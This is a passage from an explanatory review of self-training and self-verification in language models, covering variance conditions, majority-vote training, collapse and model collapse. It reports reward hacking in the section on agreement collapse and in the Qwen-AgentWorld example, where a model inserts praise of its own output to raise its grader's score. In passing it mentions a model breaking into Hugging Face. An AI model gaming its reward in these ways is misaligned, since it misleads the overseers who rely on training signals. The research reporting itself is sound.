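The near-zero gap on factual questions matters most for the argument from hallucination. Song and colleagues explain that a model either learned the fact or did not, so checking its answer adds nothing. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a much larger gap. They asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games played around 2013, and it answered 50% correctly. When shown a score and asked whether it was right, the model accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

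If GPT 5.4 judged its own answers equally well, filtering would raise their accuracy from 50% to 87%. But Davidson and colleagues supplied the incorrect scores themselves. GPT 5.4's own wrong scores would probably seem more plausible to it and so be harder to reject. Song and colleagues tested models on their own answers, which is the relevant test for a loop in which a model judges its own outputs. The two studies also used different models and questions, so they do not show how large the gap would be for a current model's own factual errors.

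Davidson and colleagues also trained smaller models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. During that stage, a model has useful knowledge that its answers do not show, so filtering could help. The gap between recognising and producing a fact usually closed as the models saw the fact more often.

After further training on a new cure that replaced an old one, the models gave the new cure when asked an open question, but they accepted both cures as correct. A loop that used such a model as its verifier could let outdated answers back into the training data.

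### The Variance Inequality

*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) gives a mathematical condition for when a loop of generator, verifier and updater improves a system. This condition leads to a result Chojecki calls the "Hallucination Barrier", perhaps the most explicit mathematical version of the sceptics' worry.

Think of the model's weights *θ* as a position on a hill, where the height *F*(*θ*) is the model's true ability on some set of tasks. The gradient *g*\* is the steepest direction uphill. The loop does not know *g*\*, so it estimates a direction *ĝ* from its own outputs and scores, and moves the weights by *ηĝ*. The step size *η* determines how far it moves. Chojecki divides the estimate into four parts:

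*ĝ* = *ρg*\* + *ξ*<sub>G</sub> + *ξ*<sub>V</sub> + *b*

- *ρ* is the alignment between the verifier's scores and true ability. At 1, the update has the full uphill component; at 0, it has none; below 0, it points downhill.
- *ξ*<sub>G</sub> is generation noise, the random error that comes from using a limited sample of outputs. Its variance is *σ*<sub>G</sub>².
- *ξ*<sub>V</sub> is verification noise, the random error in the scores. Its variance is *σ*<sub>V</sub>².
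- *b* is bias, an error that does not average out.

The derivation takes four steps.

1. For a small step, the gain in height is at least about *η*(*g*\* · *ĝ*) − (*η*²*L*/2)‖*ĝ*‖². The first term is the gain from moving uphill. The second is the most that the curve of the hill can take away, where *L* is an upper limit on the curvature.
2. Chojecki assumes that *b* is negligible and that the two kinds of noise average to zero and are unrelated to each other and to *g*\*. The average of *g*\* · *ĝ* is then *ρ*‖*g*\*‖², and the average of ‖*ĝ*‖² is *ρ*²‖*g*\*‖² + *σ*<sub>G</sub>² + *σ*<sub>V</sub>².
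3. The average gain is therefore positive if *ρ*‖*g*\*‖² is greater than (*ηL*/2)(*ρ*²‖*g*\*‖² + *σ*<sub>G</sub>² + *σ*<sub>V</sub>²).
4. Dividing both sides by ‖*g*\*‖² gives the Variance Inequality:

*ρ* > (*ηL*/2) × (*ρ*² + 1/SNR(G) + 1/SNR(V))

SNR(G) and SNR(V) are the signal-to-noise ratios of the generator and the verifier. Each is ‖*g*\*‖² divided by the variance of the corresponding noise. Random noise does not push the weights downhill on average, but it makes the steps longer and more erratic. On a narrow ridge, a long step to either side loses height.

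In a loop with *ρ* = 1, *ηL* = 0.1 and both signal-to-noise ratios at 0.1, the noise is ten times as strong as the signal. The right-hand side is 0.05 × (1 + 10 + 10) = 1.05, which is greater than 1, so the loop fails the condition. With a noiseless verifier, such as the rules of Go, the last term disappears. The right-hand side is then 0.05 × (1 + 10) = 0.55, and the loop passes with the same noisy generator.

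### The "Hallucination Barrier"

Chojecki applies the inequality to a model that judges whether its own answers are correct. He assumes that *ρ* is about 1 and that the verifier is as noisy as the generator, so the loop has to overcome two equally large noise terms, as in the failing example. He argues that realistic step sizes and curvatures will rarely satisfy the condition unless the shared signal-to-noise ratio is high, and that this helps explain why simple self-correction fails. The corollary gives no measured values for a real model, so "rarely" is his judgement rather than part of the proof.

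The word "barrier" is also too strong, because the inequality is sufficient for improvement but not necessary. It assumes the worst curvature that *L* allows, so where the actual curvature is lower, a loop can improve without satisfying the inequality.

A loop that fails can often pass by taking smaller steps. If *η* is halved in the failing example, the right-hand side becomes 0.025 × 21 = 0.525, and the loop passes with the same verifier. Chojecki proves that a safe step size exists whenever *ρ* is positive and bias is negligible. In this example *ηL* has to be below 2/21, or about 0.095, so the original value of 0.1 was only slightly too large. Under Chojecki's assumptions, then, noisy self-judgement does not prevent improvement, but the smaller steps slow it. With the best step size for each, the loop that judges itself would gain about half as much per step as the loop with a perfect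 verifier.

Those assumptions leave out the most serious danger, which is a shared false belief. Averaging over many judgements removes random noise, but a shared false belief pushes the weights in the same wrong direction every time. This error would appear in *b*, which the derivation neglects, or as a lower *ρ*, which the corollary sets near 1. With bias included, the average uphill movement is proportional to *ρ*‖*g*\*‖² + *g*\* · *b*. If the bias points downhill strongly enough to make this sum negative, no step size will help.

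A judge that confirms the same wrong date for a battle every time has no random noise, so it counts as an excellent verifier under the inequality. Chojecki suggests that a model could reduce verification noise by judging at a low temperature, a setting that makes its outputs less random. This would help the loop satisfy the inequality, but the judge would still confirm the wrong date. Chojecki acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that a model judging itself inherits its own blind spots and may reinforce them, but the inequality doesn't measure this.

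The barrier therefore overestimates how much random errors hinder self-improvement and underestimates how much systematic ones do. It also does not support the sceptics' third premise, because nothing in the inequality refers to generality. *F* can measure ability at a single board game, and *ρ* and the noise terms then concern only that game. Chojecki expects an AGI to improve across many kinds of task, including social and physical ones, but he uses this to test whether a system is an AGI, not as a condition for improving at one task.

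### Ways to improve a weak judge

#### Several judges

Chojecki proves that averaging the scores of *M* judges divides the verification noise by *M* if their errors are independent and average to zero. In the failing example, ten such judges would raise SNR(V) from 0.1 to 1. The right-hand side would fall to 0.05 × (1 + 10 + 1) = 0.6, and the loop would pass.

Real judges make correlated errors. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten judges removes only 45% of the noise, and even an unlimited number would remove at most half. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which come from different companies, made errors on the same stock-price questions more than twice as often as expected by chance. Both models were over 90% accurate on these questions, so even good judges can make the same mistakes.

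Combining scoring methods still helps somewhat. Song and colleagues had the same model score answers in three ways and kept only those that passed all three. For Qwen-2 72B, this raised the gap on school maths from 2.5 points with the best single method to 3.65. For the smallest model, which judged poorly with most of the methods, the combination did slightly worse than the best single method.

Adding a judge from another model family is probably better than adding another copy of the same model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that such judges often helped more than self-judging did, presumably because they share fewer of the generator's tendencies. With such a judge, a self-improvement loop can use a model's growing ability without relying on the model to catch its own errors.

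#### Tools and retrieval

A tool can replace the model's opinion with an external check. Huang and colleagues' experiments with an answer key give an idea of the most a perfect check could add. GPT-4's score on school maths rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key, but fell to 91.5% without it. For some tasks, a calculator or a test script can come close to a perfect check, but only where someone can state precisely what counts as a correct result.

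Looking up documents (retrieval) is weaker because the model still has to interpret what it finds. As the HalluHard results showed, a model can find a real source and still misreport it. Davidson and colleagues did not test retrieval, but they point out that a model also needs good judgement to choose among the documents it retrieves, and that language models write a growing share of those documents. If a document repeats the model's false belief, retrieving it will only make the belief seem better supported.

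#### Abstention

A judge can also reject answers it is unsure about. In the filtering example, suppose a stricter judge accepts only 50% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. It keeps 30 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so the set is 94% right but has 32 answers instead of 66. A loop can often make up for the smaller set by generating more answers, whereas a user who asks one question wants a reply. However, the stricter judge may discard correct answers to the hardest questions, which the model most needs to learn from.

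Abstention works only if the judge can detect its own uncertainty, and a model that abstains when answering questions may not abstain when checking answers. GPT 5.4 Nano, a small model, declined to answer most of Davidson and colleagues' questions on poorly documented subjects, but it did not abstain when they asked it to check a proposed answer.

For self-correction, the equivalent of abstaining is to keep the first answer. Zhang trained programs to predict whether a revision would help, based on a model's first answer, including signs of how confident the model was. On the yes-or-no reading questions, revising every answer lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the selected ones raised it to 86.0%. On the questions about cause and correlation, the same approach left Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1%, while revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%.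 Zhang describes these results as exploratory. The programs learned from questions with known answers, so the method still depended on an external check before the model was put to use.

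## What happens when language models train on their own answers

A filter that favours right answers improves a set of answers, but it may not keep improving the model that trains on them. Training changes which mistakes the model makes, and the filter has to catch the new ones too. The results so far depend heavily on where the feedback comes from.

### Feedback from known answers and running programs

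STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method from 2022, needs a set of questions with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, trains on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeats the process. It would learn nothing from the questions it gets wrong, so for those it is given the right answer and writes reasoning that leads there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this step rationalising and explains that a model can often justify an answer it could not have found.

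An answer key is an external check, but it only covers the final answer. A model might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, an invalid method that happens to give the right answer. STaR would keep that reasoning and train the model on it.

AI companies now use the same principle on a much larger scale in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. STaR only discards wrong answers, while this method trains the model to give them less often. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) credits the method with the strong results of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 in mathematics, coding and science. It is a form of self-training, since the models learn from answers they wrote themselves, but it needs problems whose answers can be checked.

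Absolute Zero uses no human-written problems. The model invents coding problems, a computer runs the code to get the correct answers, and the model trains on its attempts to solve them. For example, the model might write a short function and then predict its output for a given input. Even if the model predicts the wrong output, the computer records the true one, so the model's mistake cannot become the answer it is graded against.

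Other systems use different checks. LADDER trains a model to solve integrals, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to test by plugging in numbers. AlphaProof learned from millions of mathematical problems translated into a formal language, in which a program can check every step of a proof. As He and colleagues point out, this kind of checker remains just as reliable when the model's answers become more sophisticated. It also doesn't require any knowledge from outside its field.

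### A vote among the model's own answers

Without an answer key, a model can answer the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 101 independent attempts will be right about 98% of the time. But if each attempt has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, the majority will give that answer just as often.

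Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned this vote into a training signal. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, works on the test questions themselves but never sees the answers:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. The most common answer becomes the label.
3. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
4. The model trains on 32 of the 64 answers, which makes rewarded answers more likely.

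It made 80 passes over AIME 2024, which has 30 problems from a difficult American school competition, and 10 over MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
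| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains in mathematics were large and carried over to benchmarks the model had not trained on. Gains on GPQA were much smaller, possibly because its questions depend more on knowing facts. Song and colleagues likewise found that models gained almost nothing from judging their own factual answers.

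Part of the improvement in mathematics may be superficial. Work cited by He and colleagues attributes early gains from this kind of training to learning the right output format. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites research in which Qwen models also improved with rewards unrelated to correctness. The improvement in Llama, a different model family, is therefore useful evidence, although it is smaller.

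R-Zero has a model invent the problems as well. One model proposes problems and another solves them, learning from the majority vote among its own answers. The proposer gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers agree, which keeps the problems challenging but also steers training towards questions on which the vote is less certain. Unlike in Absolute Zero, no program checks the result of the vote.

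### How agreement turns into reward hacking

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran majority-vote training for longer and on more problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on problems from other competitions. The model's accuracy peaked at about double its starting level. On two of the training sets, this peak matched the accuracy achieved by training with known answers.

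The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, roughly halfway through the first pass, and then collapsed. With known answers, accuracy kept improving slowly past that point. During the collapse, the reward from voting rose sharply because the model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, so its repeated attempts at a problem almost always agreed.

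*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a small model trained on science questions. On two questions, one about how much sugar to add to water and the other about the maximum speed of a wheel, the model's reasoning reached the right result, but its final answer was 0. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so it received the full reward for agreement. The model had learned that agreement earned more reward. Because it had worked out the correct answers, this isn't a case of hallucination spreading through training.

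#### How a false belief becomes the training target

Voting can also reinforce a model's false belief. Suppose a model gives the same wrong date for a battle in 60% of its answers, the right date in 30%, and various other dates in 10%. The wrong date wins the vote and becomes the training label.

He and colleagues calculate what happens next. If *p* is the share of answers that match the majority, a full round of training changes it to

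*p*′ = *p*e<sup>1/*β*</sup> / (*p*e<sup>1/*β*</sup> + 1 − *p*)

Here *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. If e<sup>1/*β*</sup> is 2, each round doubles the odds of the majority answer. The wrong date rises from 60% of answers to 75%, 86%, 92% and 96% over four rounds, while the right date falls from 30% to 3%. Real updates shift the answers less in each round, but in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more common, the model will eventually give it every time.

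This fits the earlier condition that a useful judge must accept a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. On the battle question, the vote accepts 60 of the 70 wrong answers (86%) and none of the right ones. On a question where the majority is right, it accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. So the vote can be a good judge on average even if it is a very bad one on particular questions.

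*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training a small mathematics model on its own majority-vote answers helped it solve some new competition problems but made it worse at others. The paper attributes the decline to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers.

#### When the collapse comes

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting and with four rewards based on the model's confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five, and changing the training settings mostly affected when this happened. With the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

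The starting model also made a large difference. With majority voting on DAPO, the rewards of Llama-3.1-8B had stopped tracking correctness by step 40. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has less than a fifth as many weights but had already trained on worked reasoning, and more than 80% of its rewards remained correct throughout the run. This suggests that competence at the task matters more than size, which would count against the view that breadth makes self-training safe.

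### Why wrong votes sometimes do little harm

Wilson and colleagues offer an explanation for why majority-vote training works as well as it does despite wrong votes. Each training step combines adjustments from many problems, 256 in their main experiment. They found that a problem's own answers typically account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong votes therefore have little effect unless many of them push the model in the same direction.

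They tested this by corrupting a small model's rewards in two ways and comparing each resulting update with one based on correct answers. Their measure is 1 if both updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. It stayed at about 1 when they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, but fell to 0.29 when they reversed the same share by a rule that penalised long correct answers and rewarded short wrong ones. The errors in real majority votes behaved like the random reversals.

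Training on majority votes can even correct answers to problems outside the training set. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation would produce.

Training with known answers still worked better than training with voting, raising the share of all MATH-500 problems with a correct majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for voting. The training runs were short and used only one model. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when many errors share a cause, such as a common misconception. These errors are bias rather than noise, and Chojecki's Variance Inequality does not account for bias. The argument from hallucination therefore depends less on how many answers are false than on whether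 they are false in the same way.

#### Ways to delay or prevent collapse

Several remedies work at least partly:

- **Stopping early.** Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems, with their answers, and used them to find the point where accuracy peaked. This keeps most of the gain but relies on a small external check.
- **Fixed labels.** They also took all the votes from the original model instead of updating them during training. This was more stable and about equally accurate, although the labels cannot improve as the model does.
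- **Easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO delayed reward hacking through three passes. The model's own level of agreement was enough to pick out the easy problems.
- **Fewer problems.** He and colleagues found that training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer but collapsed with 512 or more. With few problems, the model soon settles on an answer to each and has little left to learn, which may explain why TTRL did well on small test sets.
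- **Stricter votes.** *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and also trains the model to avoid answers that are probably wrong.

Rewarding variety can also help, especially if it starts early. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model answered 64 multiple-choice questions and tended to collapse, settling on the same letter for most of them. Some bonuses for variety were large enough to prevent this collapse but too small to reverse it once it had happened.

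### The model's own judgement or confidence

Voting requires answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't work for tasks such as writing a letter. Self-rewarding language models, introduced in 2024, grade their own responses and train on the grades. In principle this extends self-training to almost any task, but the model can then learn to write responses that get higher grades without being better.

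*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes this problem in a model that learns to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. Another model judged the predictions, and the first model learned to add phrases praising its own output, which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. Among other remedies, the developers based part of the reward on fixed rules that praise could not influence.

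Self-judgement works better when answers are easy to check. He and colleagues tested it on a number puzzle in which a model must use arithmetic to reach a target. To make 24 from 3, 5 and 9, for example, it could answer 3 × 5 + 9. A solution takes some searching to find but only a line of arithmetic to check. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to follow instructions started above 60% accuracy and rose above 80% by judging its own answers.

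The base version of the same model was less reliable and improved with only one of two sets of checking instructions. Its judgements also became less accurate around step 200, apparently because it had started producing wrong answers that its own check accepted, before recovering. Neither version is close to AGI, so a model does not need to be very general to judge its own answers usefully on an easily checked task.

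A cheaper approach skips the judging and rewards the model for being confident. A language model gives a probability to each piece of text it produces, and researchers have turned these probabilities into several kinds of reward. They fail in different ways:

- One reward multiplies the probabilities of all the pieces. If each has a probability of 90%, an answer of 10 pieces scores 0.35 and an answer of 100 pieces scores 0.00003. The model therefore learns to write answers that are too short.
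- Others reward low average uncertainty. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the model learns to repeat itself.
- Self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities are from treating every possible next piece as equally likely. It declined more slowly in He and colleagues' tests, about as slowly as majority voting.

A model that hallucinates can be confident about falsehoods, so using its confidence as a training signal helps only to the extent that its confident answers are already more likely to be right than its other answers.

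### Sharpening and the dispute over new ability

He and colleagues argue that all these internal rewards work by sharpening, which makes a model more likely to give answers it could already reach but adds no new ones. They trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding low uncertainty. In 22 cases the model became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong, and in the other three its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

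Researchers distinguish sharpening from new ability using pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right, averaged over all the problems. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 2%, but its pass@128 is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. Training that raises the success rate to 50% makes the model far more useful, but it raises pass@128 only from 92% to almost 100%.

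Pass@1 can rise while pass@*k* falls. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. After training, it always solves the first and never the second. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, but its pass@64 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained with verifiable rewards. With many attempts per problem, the original models solved more problems than the trained ones. Another group argued that this training cannot produce solutions outside the original model's range, while Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged training can. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides. Yue and colleagues studied training with external checks, so hallucination cannot be the whole explanation for sharpening.

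There is good evidence against the strictest version of the sharpening account, in which a model can only become more confident in its initial majority answer to each problem. On MATH-500, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 66.4% of the time before TTRL, while its single answers were right 83.4% of the time afterwards. Wilson and colleagues' 13 corrected majorities are further evidence. In another experiment by He and colleagues, training on six problems with mostly wrong rewards led the model to solve two unseen problems, which shows that what a model learns from one problem can help with others.

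These results don't prove that the models gained new abilities, because the right answers may have been among their less common answers from the start. But there is no sharp line between gaining an ability and giving an existing answer more often. A language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, so in a sense it can already reach every solution. Suppose a proof has five steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 100,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 80%, it will succeed about a third of the time. The practice only made the correct steps more frequent, but the model can now regularly complete a proof that it almost never completed before.

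AlphaGo Zero's improvement from random play was comparable, since a random player would almost never produce a game as good as AlphaGo Zero's later ones. Whether language models can build up ability like this without an external check is still an open question.

### The *Phantom Gains* audit

Xu and colleagues examined whether self-training helps a model solve problems it could rarely or never solve before. They put Qwen3-8B through three rounds of training on its own answers, with 256 mathematics problems per round. Training adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, a common way to save computing power. They compared three forms of self-training:

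- STaR, which kept answers that matched an answer key
- a majority-vote version, which kept answers that matched the most common one
- a reinforcement learning version, which used the same vote but also made losing answers less likely.

For comparison, they also trained the model on correct solutions from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, which is called distillation. They ran the same tests on a copy of Qwen3-8B that received no further training, so any change in its results had to be measurement error.

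#### False gains in an untrained model

Xu and colleagues gave the frozen model the same 200 problems twice, with one answer per problem each time. It appeared to learn how to solve six problems and forget how to solve nine. They had set the model to always choose its most likely output, so its answers should not have varied. Most of the variation came from the way servers process several requests at once.

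Taking 128 answers per problem solved much of this, but not for the hardest problems. Under a common method, a model has "expanded" to a problem if it gave no right answers before training and at least one afterwards. The frozen model gave no right answers on 25 of 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions. When the same frozen model was tested again, it "expanded" to seven of those 25, with one right answer out of 128 on each.

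Luck can easily produce this result. If a model solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts, it has about a 68% chance of failing all of its first 128 attempts and a 32% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. Requiring two right answers removed all seven false gains in this comparison, but false gains remained in others. Across 110 comparisons between tests of the untrained model, the average rate of false expansion was still 5.8%.

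Xu and colleagues therefore pooled 11 separate tests of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 answers per problem. They used a statistical test on each problem to check whether a trained model did better than this baseline. The new method found no improvements in the untrained model.

#### Rarely solved problems

The untrained model had solved 22 of the 60 AIME problems no more than five times in 1,408 attempts. Where the table gives three results, they come from three separate training runs:

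| Source of feedback | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Rarely solved problems that improved (of 22) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Answer key (STaR) | +1.8 | 2 |
| Majority vote with reinforcement learning | +1.6 | 1 |
| Stronger model (distillation) | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |
| No training | – | 0 |

Distillation helped much more with these problems, by a wider margin than its overall lead would predict. STaR did little better than voting even though it had an answer key, so poor judgement cannot fully explain the result. The model may have produced too few useful solutions to difficult problems. If it solves a problem five times in 1,408 attempts, eight attempts have only about a 3% chance of including a right answer for the filter to keep.

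The result for reinforcement learning is a minimum, because the model had begun to repeat itself endlessly and many answers ran out of space. All three runs of this version collapsed in the same way. In one, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 77.9% to 85.1% just before the final collapse. Someone watching only the training signal would have thought the model was doing well.

#### Problems the model lost

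Xu and colleagues also tested STaR and the majority-vote version on 1,163 problems that the untrained model solved some of the time. They counted a problem as corrupted if the model solved it in at least half of its attempts before training and clearly less than half afterwards. STaR corrupted 106 problems and majority-vote training corrupted 88, compared with a typical count of 8 for the untrained model. More than half of these losses were larger than any change in the untrained model's success rates.

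STaR's average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the same run, so an overall gain can hide many individual losses. Its filter rejected every wrong final answer, so false labels cannot have caused these losses, and forgetting is a more likely cause.

#### Limits of the audit

The audit covers only mathematics and one fairly small model. Training was also light, with three rounds totalling about 270 steps, far fewer than in prolonged reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues chose the 1,163 problems to make losses visible, so the model would probably lose a smaller share of ordinary problems.

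The evidence on entirely new ability is inconclusive. The untrained model never solved 10 of the 22 rare problems in its 1,408 attempts. Distillation improved results on five of these across its three runs, while the self-training methods together improved results on two, a difference that could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that this training did not expand the model's abilities, but they do not claim that self-training never can.

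## What repeated updates do to a model

In Xu and colleagues' *Phantom Gains* audit, a model got worse at some problems it had usually solved after only three rounds of training on its own answers. A system that kept learning throughout its deployment would go through hundreds or thousands of updates. Small losses and errors could add up, even if each update looked harmless.

### Model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this danger with a 2024 *Nature* paper on model collapse. They trained a series of models, each only on the output of the one before. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) analyses a simplified version of this procedure. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) describes a similar procedure for language models, in which researchers fine-tune a model on human texts, have it write continuations, train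 the next model on those continuations, and repeat.

The rarest content, known as the tails of the data, disappears over the generations. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a particular disease. A sample of 500 texts has about a 61% chance of not mentioning it, in which case a model trained only on that sample cannot learn that the disease exists. The essay *Model Collapse* (2026) notes that researchers have so far seen collapse mainly in experiments.

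#### A worked example

The simplest case is a model that knows only the average height of a population and how much heights vary. Its picture of the population is a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with a mean of 170 cm and a variance of 100. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a typical person is about 10 cm from it. Each generation has two steps:

1. The current model produces *n* heights at random.
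2. The next model takes the mean and variance of those *n* heights as its own. This is the maximum-likelihood fit, meaning the curve that makes the sample most probable.

The sample's variance tends to be slightly too small, because the sample mean sits in the middle of the sample and is therefore closer to the sampled heights than the true mean is. If the current variance is *σ*², the sample mean misses the true mean by an average squared distance of *σ*²/*n*, and the new variance falls short by exactly that amount:

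expected new variance = *σ*² − *σ*²/*n* = (1 − 1/*n*)*σ*²

After *t* generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ times the original. With *n* = 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. This is an average over possible chains, and most chains lose more.

A variance of 37 means that a typical person is only about 6 cm from the mean. If the mean stayed at 170 cm, the share of people taller than 195 cm would fall from about 1 in 160 to about 1 in 55,000. But each refit also moves the mean a little at random, and after 100 generations it will typically be about 8 cm from where it started.

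Larger samples slow all of this down. With a million heights per generation, 100 generations would remove only about 0.01% of the variance.

### Keeping the original data

Shumailov's chain discards the human data after the first generation, which developers have no obvious reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with a chain that keeps the original data and adds each generation's output to it. Replacing the data tended to cause collapse, while accumulating it avoided collapse across a range of model sizes and designs.

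The height example shows why. In generation *t*, the newest sample makes up only 1/*t* of the pool, so its sampling error moves the pooled mean only 1/*t* as far. The loss of variance depends on the square of that movement, so each generation multiplies the variance by 1 − 1/(*nt*²) instead of 1 − 1/*n*. These losses shrink so quickly that, with *n* = 100, about 98% of the variance remains on average however long the chain runs. The original heights limit the loss of variance even though they make up only 1% of the pool by the hundredth generation.

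Fresh human data can have a similar effect. According to *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), Sina Alemohammad and colleagues found that self-consuming loops lose quality or diversity when each generation includes too little of this data.

### Selecting data with a verifier

Another reply to the collapse experiments is that developers don't have to train on everything a model produces. A test script that discards failed programs adds information the model may not have had, namely which programs work. Training that checks solutions against known answers or by running code can therefore improve a model even though the model writes all the solutions.

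A verifier is better at keeping out false content than at preserving diversity. Suppose a model writes programs to find the median of a list. Most of the correct programs sort the whole list, but a few use a faster method. If none of the faster programs appears in one round's sample, the next model may stop producing them, even though every program in its training data is correct.

A model can also have plenty of diversity and almost no accuracy, such as one that invents a different birthday each time someone asks about an obscure person. Keeping the original data would preserve that variety, but it would correct the dates only if the data contained the right one. Hallucination and collapse therefore need different remedies, although many rounds of careless training can produce both. In the height example, the shrinking variance is lost diversity and the drifting mean is false content.

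### Zenil's argument that closed loops must degrade

The strongest theoretical case against self-training comes from Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*. He describes each round of training as a mixture:

*P*′ = *αP* + (1 − *α*)*Q*

Here *P* is the distribution of authentic data, *Q* is the current model's output, and *α* is the share of new authentic data in the mixture. What happens depends on *α*:

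- If *α* stays at some fixed level above zero and the model learns the mixture perfectly, the model converges on the truth. With *α* at 10%, only about a tenth of the original discrepancy is left after 22 rounds.
- If *α* is zero, each finite sample misses some of the variety in the model's output, so diversity falls.
- If *α* shrinks towards zero, less and less pulls the model back towards the authentic data, and random errors make it drift.

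Zenil also draws on the data-processing inequality, a general result from information theory that processing data cannot add information about its source. Similarly, a photocopy of a photocopy cannot restore a detail that the first copy lost. He concludes that self-training without outside data cannot produce growing intelligence and that a model's hallucinations will become "truth" for its successors.

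The argument assumes that outside information eventually stops coming in. Zenil regards this as part of what autonomous self-improvement means, but Yang and colleagues, for example, use a definition that allows outside verifiers. Zenil also accepts that AlphaZero escapes the result, because the rules of the game supply the truth. He limits his claim to systems whose truth is not encoded in a "formal, executable environment", which excludes much of coding and mathematics.

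For other fields, he argues that a learned verifier would collapse along with the model, and that a model would learn to exploit a fixed but imperfect verifier. These are real risks, but he states them in a remark and doesn't prove them. An imperfect verifier can still favour right answers over wrong ones. A system can also receive information from customers' complaints, laboratory measurements or new documents, and a loop that uses these sources isn't closed, even though none of them is a formal environment.

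The data-processing inequality also limits information rather than skill. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so in that sense AlphaZero's training added no information about chess. The training still turned a random player into a superhuman one, because most of the difficulty of chess is in working out what the rules imply.

Zenil proposes combining language models with programs that search for the mechanisms behind data. His proof does not refer to a system's generality. An AGI that trained only on its own output would be in the same closed loop as a chatbot, so the proof supports a requirement for outside information, not for near-AGI.

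### Why deployed models are usually frozen

Most people who use a chatbot are talking to a model that no longer learns. Riemer and Peter (2026) explain in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that a language model's weights are fixed by the time anyone uses it. Their example is the OpenAI model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which was unchanged afterwards. In January 2026, Hassabis had told Axios that Google was looking into whether a model could keep learning in everyday use after training.

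Freezing a model's weights has practical advantages. A developer can test the model before release and expect the results to remain valid, and one user's false claims cannot alter the model for everyone else. Freezing also avoids catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material.

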